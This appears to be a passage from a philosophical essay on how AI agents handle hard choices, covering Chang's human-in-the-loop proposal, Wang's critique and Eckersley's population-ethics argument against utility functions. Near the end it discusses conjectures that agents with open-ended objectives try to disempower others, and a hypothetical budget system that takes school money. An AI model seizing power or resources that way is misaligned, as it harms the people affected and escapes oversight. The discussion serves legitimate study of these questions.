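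The designer must also justify the limits of the range of weights, which may be just as difficult as justifying one exact weight. If the speed weight runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent finds it hard to choose between A and a plan with no speed and coverage anywhere from 6.7 to 15. If the weight runs from 0.45 to 0.55, the choice is hard only when coverage is between 8.2 and 12.2.

Wang distinguishes this design from robust optimisation, which also uses a range of weights but assumes that one of them is correct. The two agents could behave identically until they had to decide what to do next. If a correct weight exists, the council should look for evidence about it and may average over the possibilities in the meantime, but more evidence won't help if no weight is correct.

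### Passing hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices, in which the options are on a par. As Wang quotes her, the machine should then "halt its processing and await human input".

Chang denies that two options being on a par ever makes it acceptable to choose between them by tossing a coin, though letting the machine do so might seem simpler. She does think a coin toss is always acceptable when someone is uncertain, when the options can't be compared, or when a vague concept leaves the answer open.

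Her reason is based on her view of what people do in hard choices. According to Cheng, she holds that someone can drift into a relationship with Harry, or can commit to him and so make him the best person to spend their life with. A machine might predict which commitment someone would make, but the prediction wouldn't make Harry any better for them. If they never commit, a machine that acts on its prediction has the wrong values.

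*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project led by Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes to build such systems. One is a hiring system that handles easy comparisons itself and refers hard ones to the hiring committee. The committee says which values matter most in the case, and its answer changes how the system judges later candidates. The team is also prototyping an app that uses a language model to help people with hard choices in their own lives. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it may show that engineers can build such a system, but probably not that the system works on real decisions.

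One objection is that redesigning AI systems would be expensive. Chang accepts this in *Ruth Chang*, an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, but thinks the redesign is necessary. Wang objects that asking people can defeat the purpose of automation. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous, and the same may be true of some medical and military systems. The designer can reduce interruptions by narrowing the range of weights, but the agent then settles more hard choices by itself.

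When the interviewer asked whether it mattered much if machines went wrong only in hard cases, Chang compared this to letting well-meaning parents choose your career, your city and the person you marry. Their choices might not be bad, but you would become the person they wanted instead of making your own life. This is a good reason not to let a machine choose someone's career, but a much weaker reason not to let it choose a car's position in its lane, because few people express who they are through that choice.

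A machine must also detect hard choices before it can refer them to anyone. Wang doubts that it could learn to do so from data about people. Records of what people choose rarely show whether they found the options incommensurable, equally good or just confusing. Researchers could survey people, but most don't know the concept, and a few experts who do wouldn't represent everyone else.

The survey might not need the concept, though, because it could include the small-improvement test. The result wouldn't be conclusive, since respondents may not notice the improvement or may not know enough about the plans.

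Smith and colleagues suggest a simpler signal for their own agents. An agent would ask for help when its curved scoring rule rejects an action that a plain sum would have chosen, and the agent has no other usable plan. This is easy to compute, but it detects where two scoring rules conflict, and people may not find those choices hard.

### What language models add

Wang criticises Chang for not saying which kind of AI she means. If someone asks an advanced language model about a hard choice, it will often label the choice as hard and give reasons for each option. That might look like the ability Chang says is missing.

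Wang replies that a model can describe a hard choice without facing one. A model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona is predicting text, and has no objective of its own to enjoy the architecture or save money. This argument is persuasive when the model only gives advice, but less so when it also books the flight. Wang thinks that even these agents work in the same way, but accepts that researchers should take their behaviour seriously.

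Developers train language models for several goals at once. DeepSeek, for example, balanced its R1 model's accuracy against alignment goals, and a method called Constitutional AI trains models to follow a written list of principles. Wang argues that in both cases training sets the trade-offs, using reward models that still give each answer a single score. If so, these models have much the same problem as a planner with fixed weights, and their trade-offs may be harder for an outsider to inspect because there need not be a list of weights.

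Researchers have also studied what models do when values conflict. Wang objects that economic studies of models' choices assume that a model always either prefers one option or is indifferent. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, a 2025 paper by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, looks at cases where a model's principles favour different answers. Such a conflict doesn't show that the choice is hard. A principle of getting more apples and a principle of getting more oranges can favour different fruit baskets even if the model clearly prefers one basket.

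The model's uncertainty is no better as a sign, because a model that gives two answers a 50% probability each may rate them equally, lack information or find them incommensurable. Researchers could learn more by running the small-improvement test on the model many times. If its answers stayed evenly split after they slightly improved one option, the model probably did not rate the original options as exactly equal, although it might have ignored the change.

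### When nobody is available to choose

Wang identifies a second limitation that would remain even if agents could recognise hard choices. People can often resolve a hard choice by thinking about what they want until they prefer one option. Wang thinks no current AI agent can do this, because none can change its objectives as people can. Some programs modify their rewards, but only under higher-level rules that people wrote for their own purposes.

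That leaves an agent with two other options when it finds a hard choice. It can ask a person, or it can pick at random, which is fast and takes few resources. Unlike Chang, Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona. But tossing a coin seems wrong for Sartre's student. If an important choice is too urgent for a person to make, Wang sees some reason to want agents that can resolve it themselves.

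Wang also considers whether this would help people hold an agent responsible. A random pick partly breaks the link between the agent's goals and what it does, so perhaps we could hold it to account only for choices it had resolved. Wang admits that most philosophers doubt that AI agents can be accountable at all.

The reasons against building such agents are at least as strong. An agent that can revise its objectives may do so in ways its designers would reject, and its decisions would be harder to explain. Perhaps people should also make some trade-offs themselves. Wang does not settle the question but offers these considerations as a framework for deciding it later.

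However, an agent can be coherent without resolving a hard choice. It can pick at random and still avoid the money pump if it remembers which options it has turned down. This is a reasonable design for choices like the one between Lisbon and Barcelona, but it provides no reason for the choice. A reason matters much more to the residents of a district that loses its buses than to someone planning a weekend away.

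### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley goes further than Wang and argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a utility function at all. The argument starts from theorems in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. One of them, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns four principles that many people find plausible. Stated roughly, they are:

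- Some population in which everyone has an excellent life is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- For any population of well-off people, adding enough badly-off people gives a result that is no better than an equal population of the same size, even if everyone in the equal population is only slightly better off than the badly-off people were.
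- If two populations are the same size and everyone is equal within the first, the first is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second.

No ranking can satisfy all four. Suppose a life at level 100 is excellent and lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living.

1. Start with the excellent population from the first principle, with everyone at 100. Raise everyone to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1. The result is at least as good as the start.
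2. If the number of added people is large enough, an equal population of the same size at 2 is at least as good as that.
3. An equal population of the same size at 3 is better still, so it is better than the population at 100.
4. But by the first principle, the population at 100 is at least as good as the population at 3.

Eckersley considers giving up one of the principles, as some philosophers do, but thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a disputed answer into a powerful system. Learning the ranking from people wouldn't help, because any complete ranking must violate a principle, whoever supplies it. Eckersley also rejects rules that favour the worst-served objective, arguing that they still contain an exchange rate and that the theorems still apply to them.

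Eckersley suggests two ways to make the objective uncertain. In one, the agent may find that two outcomes can't be ranked. It must then leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because if it left only one open, the other three would settle it by transitivity and bring back the contradiction.

In the other approach, the agent assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 100%. At least one principle therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated. With a cycle of n comparisons, this minimum is 1/n.

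An agent with such probabilities could take the option most likely to be best if it leads the next one by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This rule determines when the agent should ask, which a partial ranking alone does not. But the rule can be incoherent. For example, the agent might think that each of the council's three rankings of the bus companies, on speed, coverage and punctuality, has a one in three chance of being the correct overall ranking. Offered all three companies, it asks for help. Offered only J and K, it picks K, which has a two in three chance of being better. By the same reasoning, it picks L over K and J over L, so its choices form a cycle.

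The agent would avoid this cycle if it also had scores on a common scale and maximised their expected value. But it would then have a single utility function again, which Eckersley wanted to avoid. A larger margin would also stop the cycle here, but the agent would have to ask for help with every pair.

Eckersley ends with two unproven conjectures about powerful agents. The first is that an agent certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, because they might interfere. The second is that an agent with uncertain objectives won't do so unless the others threaten a wide range of its possible objectives.

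The second conjecture looks doubtful, because an agent unsure of its objectives may still be sure that some things would serve all of them. A council that can't decide between speed and coverage would want a bigger budget under every weighting. Suppose software with several weightings could get more buses by taking money from the schools. If none of its objectives covered schools, every weighting would favour taking the money, so the software would face no hard choice and have no reason to ask.
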